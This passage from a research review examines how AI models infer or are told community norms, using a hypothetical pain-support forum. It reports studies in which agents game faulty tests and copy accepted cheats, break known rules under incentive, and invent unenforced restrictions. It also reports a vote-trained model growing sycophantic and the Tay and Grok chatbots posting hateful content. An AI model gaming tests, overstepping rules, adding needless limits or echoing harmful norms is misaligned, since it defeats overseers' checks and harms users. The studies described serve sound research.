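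Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, tested whether models could separate the top 5 per cent of comments in 15 subreddits from those in the bottom 70 per cent. A model's score was how often it would rank a random comment from the top group above one from the bottom group, so guessing would score 0.5. Small text classifiers trained separately for each subreddit scored 0.74. The best prompted model, GPT-4o, scored 0.62 even with a description of the subreddit and the comment's parent. With simple prompts, models rejected more than 80 per cent of the comments that members had valued most, often because they treated short jokes or swear words as signs of low quality.

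Both benchmarks used models that are now well behind the best, so the size of the gap is probably out of date. A single classifier trained on all 15 subreddits scored 0.73, almost as high as the separate classifiers. Most of what the classifiers learned about popularity must have been common to all the subreddits, so little of it could have reflected local norms.

### Norm or style

A model trained on acceptance signals learns whatever distinguishes popular replies from unpopular ones. On the pain forum, that would include the restraint about advice, but also the sign-off "soft evening", which appears in nearly every accepted reply. DGRO can't separate the norm from the habit because it rewards replies for being typical, and both are typical.

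Much of what earns votes depends on style. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2025) examined 11 million posts from 100 subreddits and tried to separate the effect of wording from the effects of the author's reputation and the time of posting. Posts that opened a broad discussion had about 43 per cent higher odds of a high score than narrow requests for help, and clearer writing also raised the odds considerably. Toxic language lowered them by only about 5 per cent. The subreddits' written rules dealt mostly with civility and formatting, and none of the rules the researchers checked explained how to write a post that members would like. Clear writing is popular, but members of a pain forum don't sanction each other for writing unclearly.

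Training on a community's votes also doesn't guarantee that a model picks up the community's style. In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) trained a model on comments from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit community for people in crisis. They paired very high-scoring comments against low-scoring ones, and popular human comments against the model's own drafts. On a formality scale from 0 to 1, the community's replies averaged 0.53 and the trained model's averaged 0.98. Hired raters found the model's replies much more empathetic than the community's, but these raters weren't members of the community.

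Kim and colleagues also tested the model on counselling replies. It scored 0.10 for unsolicited medical advice, where lower is better, and GPT-4 scored 0.01. The pain forum's moderators would want to see this result before any on empathy.

Predicting votes more accurately can even produce a worse model. For *KARMA* (2026), Scott and Roberts trained a scoring model on 400,000 Reddit comments to predict which ones would do well, then used its scores to train other language models. Adding the subreddit's name and the time of posting improved the predictions by 3 to 4 per cent. But Falcon 1B, a language model trained with the more accurate predictor, became more toxic and more inclined to agree with users than it had been before this training. Scott and Roberts suspect that the predictor used the name and time as shortcuts and learned less about the comments themselves.

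The result is consistent with the benefit that Kumar and colleagues found from names, because they wanted answers suited to one subreddit, while Scott and Roberts wanted skills that carry over to any conversation. However, Scott and Roberts also found that all six models they trained on ordinary chats, using the scores derived from Reddit without the extra information, became less truthful on a test of common misconceptions. Votes seem to reward some things that people like to hear, and training on votes from a community that applauds cruelty would have worse effects.

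Subject matter can also be mistaken for a norm. When Lin and Wei asked models to identify a community from its members' votes on several replies, GPT-4o was right 84 per cent of the time. It kept 92 per cent of that accuracy when they removed the votes, so it was mostly identifying the community from the text. In their test of writing, they told the judges to consider only tone, style and habits of communication, so a model could score well by recommending magnesium in the forum's voice.

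Hebert, Kopp and Cohen (2026), in *Community Norms in the Spotlight*, propose teaching a model norms before it is trained for any particular task. Their models analyse whole discussions, for instance to detect hate speech. In some exercises, the model would work out which comment replies to which, or reconstruct a hidden comment from those around it. In others, it would learn to place threads from the same community close together and threads from different communities far apart.

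The researchers have tried only the last kind of exercise, using groups of communities with overlapping membership. In a plot of the results, left-leaning discussions are separate from right-leaning ones, and younger communities from older ones. They haven't yet tested whether this helps with any task. Such groups also discuss different things, so the model could have separated them by topic without learning how members expect one another to behave.

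### Whose conduct the model learns from

Acceptance signals show which messages a community accepted, but not why. A tip to take magnesium may stay on the forum because people liked it or because the moderators had no rule against it. A member may upvote a sympathetic reply because it gives no advice, because it is funny, or because she likes its author. The person in distress may be too tired to vote, and Kim and colleagues point out that upvotes may reflect what feels good to bystanders rather than what helps that person.

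The signals also come only from people who stayed and took part. If a third of the pain forum's newcomers want practical suggestions, get none and leave within a week, the archive won't reflect their preferences, and the norm against advice will look more widely shared than it was among everyone who came for help. The archive also misses people who read without posting or voting. Gerard and Volkova warn that a model trained on acceptance may encode the values of whoever holds power in the community, although its replies will affect the others too.

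Even among active members, a model that learns from votes will learn slightly less from newcomers' posts than from regulars'. *The Language of Approval* reports that newcomers to a subreddit have about 6 per cent lower odds of a high score, after allowing for how they write. Disagreement is lost too. Reddit publishes only vote totals, so Kumar and colleagues have to treat each community as having one preference. If 30 members upvote a tip and 70 upvote a later sympathetic reply, the training pair records only that the reply scored higher.

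These problems also occur without training, since a newcomer who reads the threads sees only what the active members did. But a preference in a model's weights is hard to find and takes more training to change, whereas a moderator can correct a sentence in a prompt.

Gerard and Volkova don't regard acceptance as consent or endorsement, and they consider DGRO unsuitable for aligning models across a whole platform. It suits large, stable communities with established norms and values that fit the model's purpose. If a community is small, polarised, harmful or changing quickly, they think people still need to supervise the training directly. They also note that coordinated voting could corrupt the signal. Without the community's consent and some way for members to object, they would use DGRO only to study norms, not to deploy a model. For sensitive places such as mental health forums, they want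 the people affected to be consulted first. The pain forum's moderators could start by asking members whether they want their posts used as training data.

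## What happens when the same norm is stated or left to be inferred

Members might ask whether a model needs their posts, or whether a rule on the moderators' page would work as well, before they hand the posts over. We can't tell from the studies described so far. Winiarek and colleagues told models that a norm might exist, but never what it was. Suppose the moderators gave a written rule to GPT-5.6 Sol and old threads to Llama 3.3 70B. If GPT-5.6 Sol then gave less unwanted advice, the reason could be the rule or the better model. A fair comparison keeps the model, the norm and the task the same, and changes only whether the model is told the norm or has to infer it.

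Li and colleagues made this comparison in *NormGym*, published in November 2026.

### A café with a hidden norm

The model controls one of six to ten figures on a grid that represents a café. Planning programs move the others. Each figure wears an orange, green or blue shirt, which marks its social group, and at each step it moves one square or waits. The model must reach two goals in order, such as taking a seat and then leaving. It earns 10 points for each goal and loses 0.1 for each step and 5 for causing a collision. Breaking the hidden norm loses it 20 points, as much as it earns for reaching both goals.

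The researchers wrote 50 arbitrary norms in four families. Access norms restrict where a figure may go, for example by forbidding the left door. Procedure norms restrict how or when it may move, such as only on even-numbered turns. Coordination norms prescribe the shape of the queue at the counter, such as a bend or a zigzag. Allocation norms share out seats, doors and space. One might require orange figures to leave by the left door, green ones by the bottom door and blue ones by the right door.

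The model has 200 steps to learn the norm. Any figure that breaks it gets a red X for one step, and one of the planning programs ignores the norm so that the model can see violations. At every step the model records its best guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess. Its last guess then stays fixed for six new episodes, three in the café and three in a place it hasn't seen, such as a library or a post office. In each episode the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm, so a model that ignores the norm can't comply by luck.

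An episode counts as a success only if the model reaches both goals without any violations. The researchers required it to reach the goals because doing nothing is an easy way to comply. Likewise, a model that never posted on the pain forum would break none of its norms. The researchers also trained simpler programs by trial and error, for a million steps on each norm. In the café, these programs reached nearly all their goals when trained without penalties. With penalties, they spent more than half their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of episodes they only waited.

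### Finding the norm and following it

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0 per cent of the café episodes when it had to infer the norm and in 90.7 per cent when the researchers told it the norm. Of the 56 points it lost when inferring, 46.7 were therefore due to difficulty finding the norm and 9.3 to difficulty carrying it out. A planning program that had the norm succeeded every time, so every episode was possible and the 9.3 points reflect the model's mistakes. In unfamiliar places the two scores were 40.7 and 88.7 per cent, so the shortfall divides similarly.

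| Norm family | GPT-5.6 Sol, norm inferred (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol, norm stated (%) | Claude Opus 5, norm inferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 69.4 | 100.0 | 69.4 |
| Procedure | 45.5 | 84.8 | 48.5 |
| Coordination | 20.8 | 91.7 | 66.7 |
| Allocation | 48.5 | 84.8 | 30.3 |
| All 50 norms | 44.0 | 90.7 | 55.3 |

Stating the norm made the largest difference for queues. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely worked out the shape of a queue on its own, but it could join one correctly once it had a description. Procedure and allocation norms were harder to follow even when stated, perhaps because the model had to keep track of turns or of who was sitting where.

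Claude Opus 5 inferred norms best, scoring 55.3 per cent in the café and 51.3 per cent elsewhere. The researchers didn't test it with the norm stated, so nobody can divide its shortfall in the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24.0 per cent in the café, and none of the four small open-weight models passed 4 per cent. Each model learned each norm only once, so its score rests on 50 learning runs. Some of Claude's 11-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore be luck, but the 46.7-point gap between inferring a norm and being told it is much too large to be.

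A wrong guess can also stop a model from reaching its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 99.7 per cent of its goals when it knew the norm and 86.3 per cent when it didn't, probably because it was obeying rules that nobody enforced. All the stronger models invented such rules. In Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43 per cent of the separate rules had no basis in the true norm. In one run it correctly described a queue that bent to the left, then added a required exit route and several forbidden areas. On the pain forum, a model might correctly withhold advice but also refuse to mention sleep, though no norm forbids it.

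Li and colleagues based the human score of 88 per cent on the best result for each norm, not the average. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, so about four people tried each one. If each attempt either passed or failed, and everyone had a 41 per cent chance of passing, the best of four attempts would still pass 88 per cent of the time. The result establishes that people can solve most of the norms, which was its purpose, but it isn't evidence that a typical person does better than Claude Opus 5.

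### When a model knows the rule and breaks it

In NormGym, a model that knew the norm had good reason to follow it. The 9.3 points might grow in a setting where models also have a reason to break it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing agents whose prompt contained a rule, such as buying only from environmentally certified suppliers when an order exceeds $1,000. Most of the models always complied with a strictly worded rule when they had no other incentive. They complied much less when the prompt also specified the penalty for a violation, and a manager who asked an agent to save money could get it to break the rule. In 96 per cent of more than 6,000 violations, the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning.

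A model may also try to follow a rule and fail. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), three models played poker, and adding a decision rule to the prompt didn't reliably make any of them follow it more often. Claude Haiku often misapplied the rule. DeepSeek-Reasoner seldom did, but it applied the rule to poor estimates of its chances of winning.

Applying the forum's rule also requires the model to estimate whether a member has asked for advice. A model could reproduce "no advice unless asked" word for word and still answer "I'm out of ideas" with a list of remedies.

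### Which evidence the models used

In NormGym, the models' guesses about the norms improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking norms and being sanctioned. GPT-5.6 Sol graded every guess against the true norm, and people who reviewed 300 of the grades agreed with about 70 per cent of them. The guesses improved most after a model's own violations. These are informative because a newcomer would have acted the same way with or without the norm. The guesses improved less after another figure's violation and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. Most of the human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

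In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that nobody may move within six squares of a figure from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other figures made 173 such moves, and none got a red X. NormGym sanctions every violation immediately, so any one of those moves was enough to refute the belief, but the model kept it until its own move drew a penalty at step 96. The prompt explained what a red X meant without promising that every violation would get one, but 173 moves without a red X were still strong evidence against the belief.

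The way the researchers presented the evidence may explain part of this pattern. When the model broke the norm, the prompt reported it in words, and the model's record of past steps noted it. When another figure broke the norm, the only sign was the red X in the current picture. The record listed where the other figures had been over the last ten steps, but not which of them had been sanctioned. The model could hardly learn from another figure's past violation unless it happened to have written about it at the time. A version that reported everyone's sanctions in words would show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

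Everything on the pain forum is in words, so a model would at least see the sanctions other members receive in the same form as those it receives itself. If it still learned mainly from its own mistakes, a member would have to receive an unwelcome reply for each lesson. The moderators could reduce the number of these replies by letting the model practise on old threads first, with the members' real reactions hidden until it has drafted a reply.

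Li and colleagues also tried to teach the skill directly by training Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model with about 4 billion weights, on 33 of the norms. In one kind of exercise, the model read a record of an episode and picked the hidden norm from a list. In another, it chose a permitted move, and in a third it judged whether another figure's move broke the norm. They then tested it on 17 norms it hadn't seen, each from a family it had trained on.

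The untrained model never succeeded. The best training, which combined choosing moves with judging other figures' moves, raised success to 13.7 per cent, or seven of 51 episodes. The model improved far more at the exercises. For example, its accuracy at judging moves rose from 53 to 84 per cent. But it still hardly changed its guesses after watching others. The researchers trained only one small model, so the result is weak evidence about what the same training would do for a leading one.

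### Why GPT-5.6 Sol copied less

The distractor test in NormGym gave each of the other figures an unenforced habit, such as pausing after each move or always using the same door. GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms, while the smaller models in Wynn and colleagues' debates copied habits freely. The two norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol got worse both forbade using a door. In one of those cases, it inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the other figures' pauses and missed the rule about the door.

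Model size is the obvious explanation, since GPT-5.6 Sol is far stronger than anything that learned norms in the debates. But the test also used only norms that the model had already solved perfectly, and a model is least likely to be misled about a norm it detects easily. A test on norms it solves half the time would be more informative. Success also doesn't rule out copying, because a figure that obeyed the norm and also paused after every move would have passed if it reached its goals in time.

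The sanctions also differed. A red X publicly identifies one figure and one move. In the debates, the other agents' silence could be a response to anything in a message, so copying every feature was safer. NormGym's prompt also told the model that its aim was to infer a norm, a hint that greatly helped some models in the group chats of Winiarek and colleagues.

The pain forum's sanctions are more like the silence than the red X, so GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance to distraction may not carry over to the forum, even if the forum used the same model.

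### Official rules against moderators' decisions

Research on content moderation makes a similar comparison using norms that people actually enforce. To predict which comments moderators will remove, a program can use the community's rules or learn from comments they removed in the past.

*Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) compared how well programs detected violations in 97 subreddits, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a program catches most violations and rarely flags anything else. A small classifier trained on each subreddit's removals scored 0.81. ChatGPT scored 0.70 when given only the subreddit's name and 0.68 when given the official rules.

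The researchers give two reasons why the rules didn't help. About 70 per cent of violations are ones such as abuse and spam, which ChatGPT recognises without the rules, and the rules often leave out the standards that moderators apply in the other cases. On r/Games, for instance, moderators often removed criticism of games companies, which would be hard to predict from a rule against low-quality comments. The wording of the prompts may also have mattered. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the name, they asked whether moderators would delete the comment, but when they gave it the rules, they asked whether the rules prohibited it. The answers can differ if moderators don't enforce their rules exactly.

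The rules did help in a few communities with unusual standards. On r/fantasyfootball, they raised ChatGPT's score from 0.32 to 0.48, though the trained classifier reached 0.82. The pain forum's advice norm is similarly unusual, so a page that states it should help a model more than a page that forbids insults.

*SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) found a gap of similar size on 15 subreddits. GPT-4o, with the rules and the preceding comment in its prompt, matched the moderators' decisions 65.8 per cent of the time. A much smaller model, given the same information and also trained on 8,000 past decisions, matched 77.9 per cent. Guessing would have matched half. Adding two or four example decisions to the large models' prompts helped little.

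The trained models caught many more of the comments that moderators had removed than the other models did, but they also flagged more harmless comments, especially short ones. On the pain forum, some false alarms would be acceptable in a filter that checks the model's drafts, because the model can write another reply, but not in a filter that removes members' own posts.

Training on decisions can also teach a standard that nobody intended. Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT and Claude write 50 comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them, and 16 of the 60 classifiers they tested flagged all 50. Moderators had removed so many complaints about moderation that the word "mod" alone was enough to get a comment flagged. A written rule against abusing moderators would be less likely to cause that mistake, and someone could edit the rule if it did.

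### Labelling examples, writing rules or prompting

Moderators also have to produce the rules or labels, and some people find one much easier than the other. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, asked 37 people with no programming experience to build filters for YouTube comments on videos about gun control. Each person first marked 100 comments as "keep" or "remove" so that the researchers could test the filters against that person's own judgments. The person then had 15 minutes with each of three tools. One learned from comments the person labelled, another removed comments that matched keyword rules, and the third used a prompt the person wrote for GPT-4.

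The prompts had the highest average F1 score, 0.14 above labelling and 0.11 above keyword rules, because they caught more of the unwanted comments. Accuracy, the share of all comments classified correctly, didn't differ significantly between the tools. People using prompts came within 5 per cent of their best F1 score after about five minutes and then found it hard to improve further. They also had to read fewer comments, an average of 53 compared with 133 for labelling, which matters when many of the comments are vile.

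Despite these results, the participants didn't clearly prefer any one tool. Those who knew a bad comment when they saw it but couldn't say why found labelling easiest. Prompts suited people with clear, general preferences, and keyword rules suited people who wanted to avoid a particular topic, such as a bombing. When a prompt kept failing, many people pasted in comments it had misclassified, so they ended up labelling examples inside a written instruction.

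The study compares whole tools, so it can't separate the effect of each method from the effect of the program behind it. The labels trained a simple statistical classifier, while the prompts went to GPT-4, which had already been trained on a great deal of text containing insults. If GPT-4 had received the labelled examples, labelling might have done much better. Each participant also taught a private preference that no group enforced. For the pain forum, the finding about effort is more useful. A regular who can't define "asking for advice" could probably still sort 50 old posts into those that ask and those that don't.

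### Classifiers that read a policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released two models for people who would rather write a policy than collect labels. Each takes a written policy and a piece of content and reasons about whether the content breaks the policy. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the company's tests. In the hardest one, a model received several policies at once and got credit only if its labels were right for all of them. The larger of the two, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, did this 46.3 per cent of the time. The general-purpose model it was based on did so 32.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-5-thinking, a much larger model, 43.2 per cent.

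Training had therefore made the model better at applying policies in general. But OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than a model that reads the policy, though it gives no figures for the difference. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the policy-reading models where developers have too few examples to train a good classifier, where the subject is nuanced, or where explanations matter more than speed. All three conditions fit the pain forum, which will never have tens of thousands of labelled posts.

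The advantage of labels may be shrinking. In *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026), one model summarises a post and a second applies the policy to the summary. A version of the second model trained on no real violations came within 0.2 per cent of the F1 score of a version trained on the full data. Labels can also be useful without training a model on them. The system in *Case as Judge* (2026) looks up similar past cases, and each sufficiently similar case counts as a vote.

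A model given a policy may still ignore it and go by its general sense of what looks harmful. *CoPE* (2025) prevents this by training the model on the same content under contradictory policies, with different labels. The magnesium tip, for example, would violate the pain forum's page but be acceptable under a page written for the college friends, who like practical suggestions. The model can label both cases correctly only by reading the policy. This method nearly reverses the NormGym comparison, since it keeps the content fixed and changes the norm.

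### A statement that is always correct

The 46.7-point gap in NormGym measures the value of a norm that is written down accurately and completely. NormGym starts with a written norm and builds a community that enforces exactly that norm, so the statement given to GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't be wrong or incomplete. In a real community, the norm usually exists before anyone tries to describe it, and the description can be wrong. The moderators' second draft, for example, forbade the model from telling the man with the numb groin to go to hospital. Under NormGym's scoring, a model that followed that draft exactly would have had a perfect score.

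The test also included only norms that somebody could state. It therefore left out the norms that documents handle worst, the ones members recognise case by case but can't put into words. These norms have no true statement that an experimenter could give a model. Inference had its own disadvantage, because the norms in the test were arbitrary and a model couldn't guess them from their purpose.

The moderation studies, by contrast, tend to favor inferred norms because they treat the moderators' decisions as correct. On r/changemyview, where members award a "delta" to someone who changes their mind, the trained models flagged some comments that misused the award. The rules forbade such comments, but the moderators had left them up, so Zhan and colleagues had to count the models as wrong even though they thought the models were right. When moderators enforce their rules unevenly, a program that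 learns from their decisions will match them better than one that applies the rules.

A fair comparison for the pain forum would give one copy of the model the page that the moderators actually wrote, including its gaps, and another copy the old threads. Both copies would then reply to new posts, including several like "I'm out of ideas", and members would judge the replies without knowing which copy wrote them.

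## Communities that break their own rules or reward harmful conduct

Members who judge those replies by the no-advice norm may have recently broken it themselves. Someone whose pain has finally eased wants to tell everybody what worked, even if she would resent the same tip from a stranger. Enough posts like hers would make the archive look as if the forum had no such norm, and so would tips that drew no objection because nobody read them or had the energy to object. A forum can also have a norm that members consistently follow and enforce but that hurts people, such as mocking anyone who admits to taking prescribed opioids.

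If members break a norm they hold, a newcomer that infers norms by counting their posts will miss it. If violations go unpunished, a newcomer that takes silence for approval will miss it too. When a community enforces a harmful norm, a newcomer can infer the norm perfectly and then join in harmful conduct, such as mockery. Leibo and colleagues define norms by a community's conventional patterns of sanctioning, so their definition includes cruel norms as well as kind ones.

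### Norms that members hold and often break

The earlier calculation assumed that 95 per cent of replies contain no unrequested advice if the norm exists, and 60 per cent if it doesn't. Suppose instead that members comply only 60 per cent of the time even though the norm exists. A reply without unrequested advice is then equally probable either way, so its likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.60, or 1. The ratio for a reply with such advice is 0.40/0.40, also 1. The newcomer therefore can't learn whether the norm exists by counting replies, however many there are.

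Only reactions still carry information. As before, a violation draws a sanction with probability 0.5 if the norm exists and 0.02 if it doesn't.

| Observation | Likelihood ratio if members comply 95% of the time | Likelihood ratio if members comply 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A member replies without advice | 1.58 | 1 |
| A member gives advice and draws a sanction | 3.1 | 25 |
| A member gives advice and nobody minds | 0.06 | 0.51 |

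When regulars break the norm this often, their tips are as uninformative as the newcomer's own, and one objection outweighs four ignored tips.

A newcomer that assumes the wrong rate of compliance can badly misjudge whether a norm exists. Suppose it reads ten replies, of which six contain no advice, two contain tips that draw a sanction, and two contain tips that nobody objects to. If it expects 60 per cent compliance, the likelihood ratios multiply to about 163, and its belief in the norm rises from 0.2 to 0.98. If it expects 95 per cent compliance, they multiply to about 0.63, and its belief falls to 0.14. The newcomer could avoid this mistake by treating a norm that members often break and a norm that they nearly always follow as separate candidates.

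Sixty per cent is an extreme case, because the norm no longer affects what anyone posts, only what they object to. Lower rates of violation are probably common, but researchers have hardly tested them. Cranefield and Dhiman's robot-arm program coped when the norm was violated up to a quarter of the time. In the debates run by Wynn and colleagues, every established member complied, and in NormGym only one figure ignored the norm. None of these studies shows how a leading language model would cope with a group that breaks its own norm four times in ten. There is some reason to expect difficulty, because the models in NormGym learned least from other people's conduct and most from their own mistakes.

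### Violations that nobody punishes

The ratio of 0.51 for an ignored tip averages over tips that members read and tips that they missed. Under the earlier figures, members notice 70 per cent of tips and object to 70 per cent of those. If the newcomer knows that nobody else opened the thread, the ratio is 1, because silence was certain with or without the norm. If it knows that other members read the tip, the ratio is about 0.3. A count of each thread's viewers would therefore be worth adding to the archive.

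Members may also notice a violation and not care. If they never care, the forum has a habit of leaving out advice but no norm against giving it. If they usually care but let one piece of advice pass because its author is having a terrible week, the norm still exists. The newcomer has to see several incidents to tell these cases apart.

Unpunished violations are common on Reddit. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, about 6 per cent of the comments that moderators left up in 97 large subreddits in 2016 broke norms shared across the site, as did about 4 per cent in 2020. Most were personal attacks or inflammatory political claims. The violations averaged a score of 7.3 in 2016, compared with 10.3 for comments in general, and drew as many direct replies. A model trained to treat upvotes and replies as signs of acceptance would count many of these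 comments as welcome.

Silence can also hide disapproval. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) surveyed people about opinions that members of online communities hold but don't voice. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated their likelihood of upvoting an opinion at 5.5 on average and of sharing it at 3.9. If members of the pain forum are similar, some who dislike a tip will never object to it publicly, though they might upvote somebody who does.

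### Describing a case and judging it

Some violations go unpunished because members don't consider them violations. Suppose a forum bans unrequested advice, and its moderators pay people to mark every old reply that contains advice and every post that asks for it. If a program then lists each unrequested tip as a breach, the list will include "a heated blanket got me through January", which many regulars would allow.

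In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) measured how much such a list differs from people's judgement. They wrote four short codes: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in the meals. For each code they collected 2,000 images or comments, and 20 people labelled every item in each of two conditions.

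In the descriptive condition, people said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a person found any of the features. In the normative condition, people read the code and said whether the item violated it. Since the codes depend only on the features, the two methods should give the same answer.

People's answers usually made an item a violation more often when they described it than when they judged it directly. The average difference between the two conditions was about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and about 20 for meals and dogs. Telling people in the descriptive condition what the judgement was for, such as whether the clothes would suit an office, did not remove the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge because a wrong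 accusation, unlike a wrong description of a photograph, may harm somebody.

The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on people's direct judgements. Classifiers trained on descriptions were less accurate and predicted violations too often. Their accuracy fell by as much as it would from adding random errors to 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels, or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. For comments, training a small model on judgements instead of descriptions improved its accuracy by 5.5 per cent, while using a larger model still trained on descriptions improved accuracy by 2.1 per cent.

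All the participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and they judged invented codes that no community enforced. The classifiers are also far simpler than current language models, so the size of the effect may have changed. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) tests current models for a related confusion. It gives them the same scenarios with two candidates, one from a privileged group and one from a marginalised group, and asks both a descriptive question about who is most likely to get something and a normative one. Its subject is discrimination, not local norms, but a model that confuses the two questions would also have trouble on a forum, where it must distinguish what members do from what they approve of.

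The pain forum can follow two easy recommendations when labelling its old replies. Labellers should answer "does this break our norm about advice?" instead of "does this contain advice?", and they should be forum members, since the model has to match members' judgement.

### How an accepted violation spreads among models

A newcomer may mistake an ignored violation for an approved one and commit another, so that later newcomers see two violations. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, using about 20,000 AI agents that write software. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty visible test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain why if they couldn't finish the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass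 anyway, for instance by having the program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

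In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to follow, 33 per cent cheated despite a written rule against it. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling teams that any code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and did not receive it.

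Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one cheat in 172, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater cut cheating from 96 to 68 per cent. A warning from an honest teammate in the group chat cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84 when the record didn't label the cheat, but 82 per cent cheated despite the warning when the record labelled it as accepted.

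Vaid compares the agents to people who see others break a rule and get away with it, and so take acceptance as evidence of what the group tolerates. In support of this, the same code spread much more when the record labelled it as accepted. But a teammate's cheat also showed the agents how to pass a test that no honest attempt had passed, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats too. In networks of 256 agents with no labels, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Both explanations are probably right. Only the effect of apparent permission should carry over to the pain forum, since nobody there needs an example to learn how to recommend magnesium.

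The effect isn't universal. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test in all of them. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the figures don't show how often such a chain would start by itself. They also don't show whether it would happen in conversation, because every task was a programming problem.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* found similar differences between models when a prompt described enforcement as weak. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed a strictly worded rule about suppliers, but this fell to 34 per cent of the time when the prompt also included a statement that an audit was unlikely and the fine was small. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, obeyed every time under both prompts.

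### Harmful norms that a group enforces

If the pain forum's regulars did mock people for taking opioids, every method of inference in the previous sections would correctly identify this as a norm. Members would comply, sanctions would be frequent and public, and the newcomer would soon be nearly certain of the norm. Jacniacki and Bilski warn that agents better at inferring norms may be more likely to mirror toxic behaviour in groups that reward it. Training on acceptance has the same weakness, since DGRO favours whatever is typical of a community, including its prejudices.

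In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for young adults in the United States that conversed with people on Twitter. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages that echoed the worst of its users, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, apologised in a blog post, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He blamed a coordinated attack by some users who had exploited a vulnerability, which he didn't describe. He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. He also mentioned XiaoIce, an earlier Microsoft chatbot used by about 40 million people in China, and said the company had wondered whether such a system would do as well in a very different culture.

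Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of xAI's explanation. An update the night before had brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. The company identified three passages as the cause by removing parts of the instructions and testing the results. One told Grok to understand "the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect that in its response, another to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging, and the third not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

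According to xAI, the instruction about tone and context led Grok to prioritize earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over responding responsibly or refusing. In effect, the company had told the model to infer how people in a thread talk and to talk the same way. A forum that tells its model to "match the tone of the conversation" is giving it much the same instruction.

The company at fault gave this explanation, though, and it blamed the three passages together, so the explanation doesn't show how much harm came from matching tone alone. Engadget reports that Grok produced some of its Nazi references without prompting from users. The instruction to be willing to offend, or something in the model's training, may explain those better than imitation does. The company removed the old instructions, rebuilt the system around them and published the new prompt.

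### Remedies and their costs

The calculation suggests learning from sanctions and giving little weight to how common a behaviour is. This remedy helps when members often break a norm they hold, but not when the norm itself is harmful, because members enforce harmful norms with sanctions too. It also needs many visible sanctions, and a quiet forum may have only a few a month. Current models don't reliably learn from sanctions either. The modules that Wynn and colleagues designed to attend to sanctions still copied unenforced habits.

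A model can see a sanction only if it also sees the violation, and Vaid's results suggest that it may then copy the violation. If the forum's moderators leave a tip in the archive marked "removed", the model may copy it anyway. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting rejected work from the record stops the copying, but deletion would also remove the evidence that anybody objected. The risk of copying is probably smaller on the forum than in the experiments, where cheating was the only way to pass.

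Another remedy is to give moderators' decisions more weight than members' reactions. Moderators have usually thought about the norm, and members know whom to complain to. But moderators may not judge as members do. Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, surveyed 798 users of a subreddit where people invite others to change their minds. Four of its five rules each had the support of more than 70 per cent of these users. The researchers also showed them comments reported for breaking a rule and asked what should happen to each. The correlation between the users' opinions and what the moderators had done ranged from only 0.14 to 0.45, depending on the rule. Users did little better when asked to predict the moderators' decisions.

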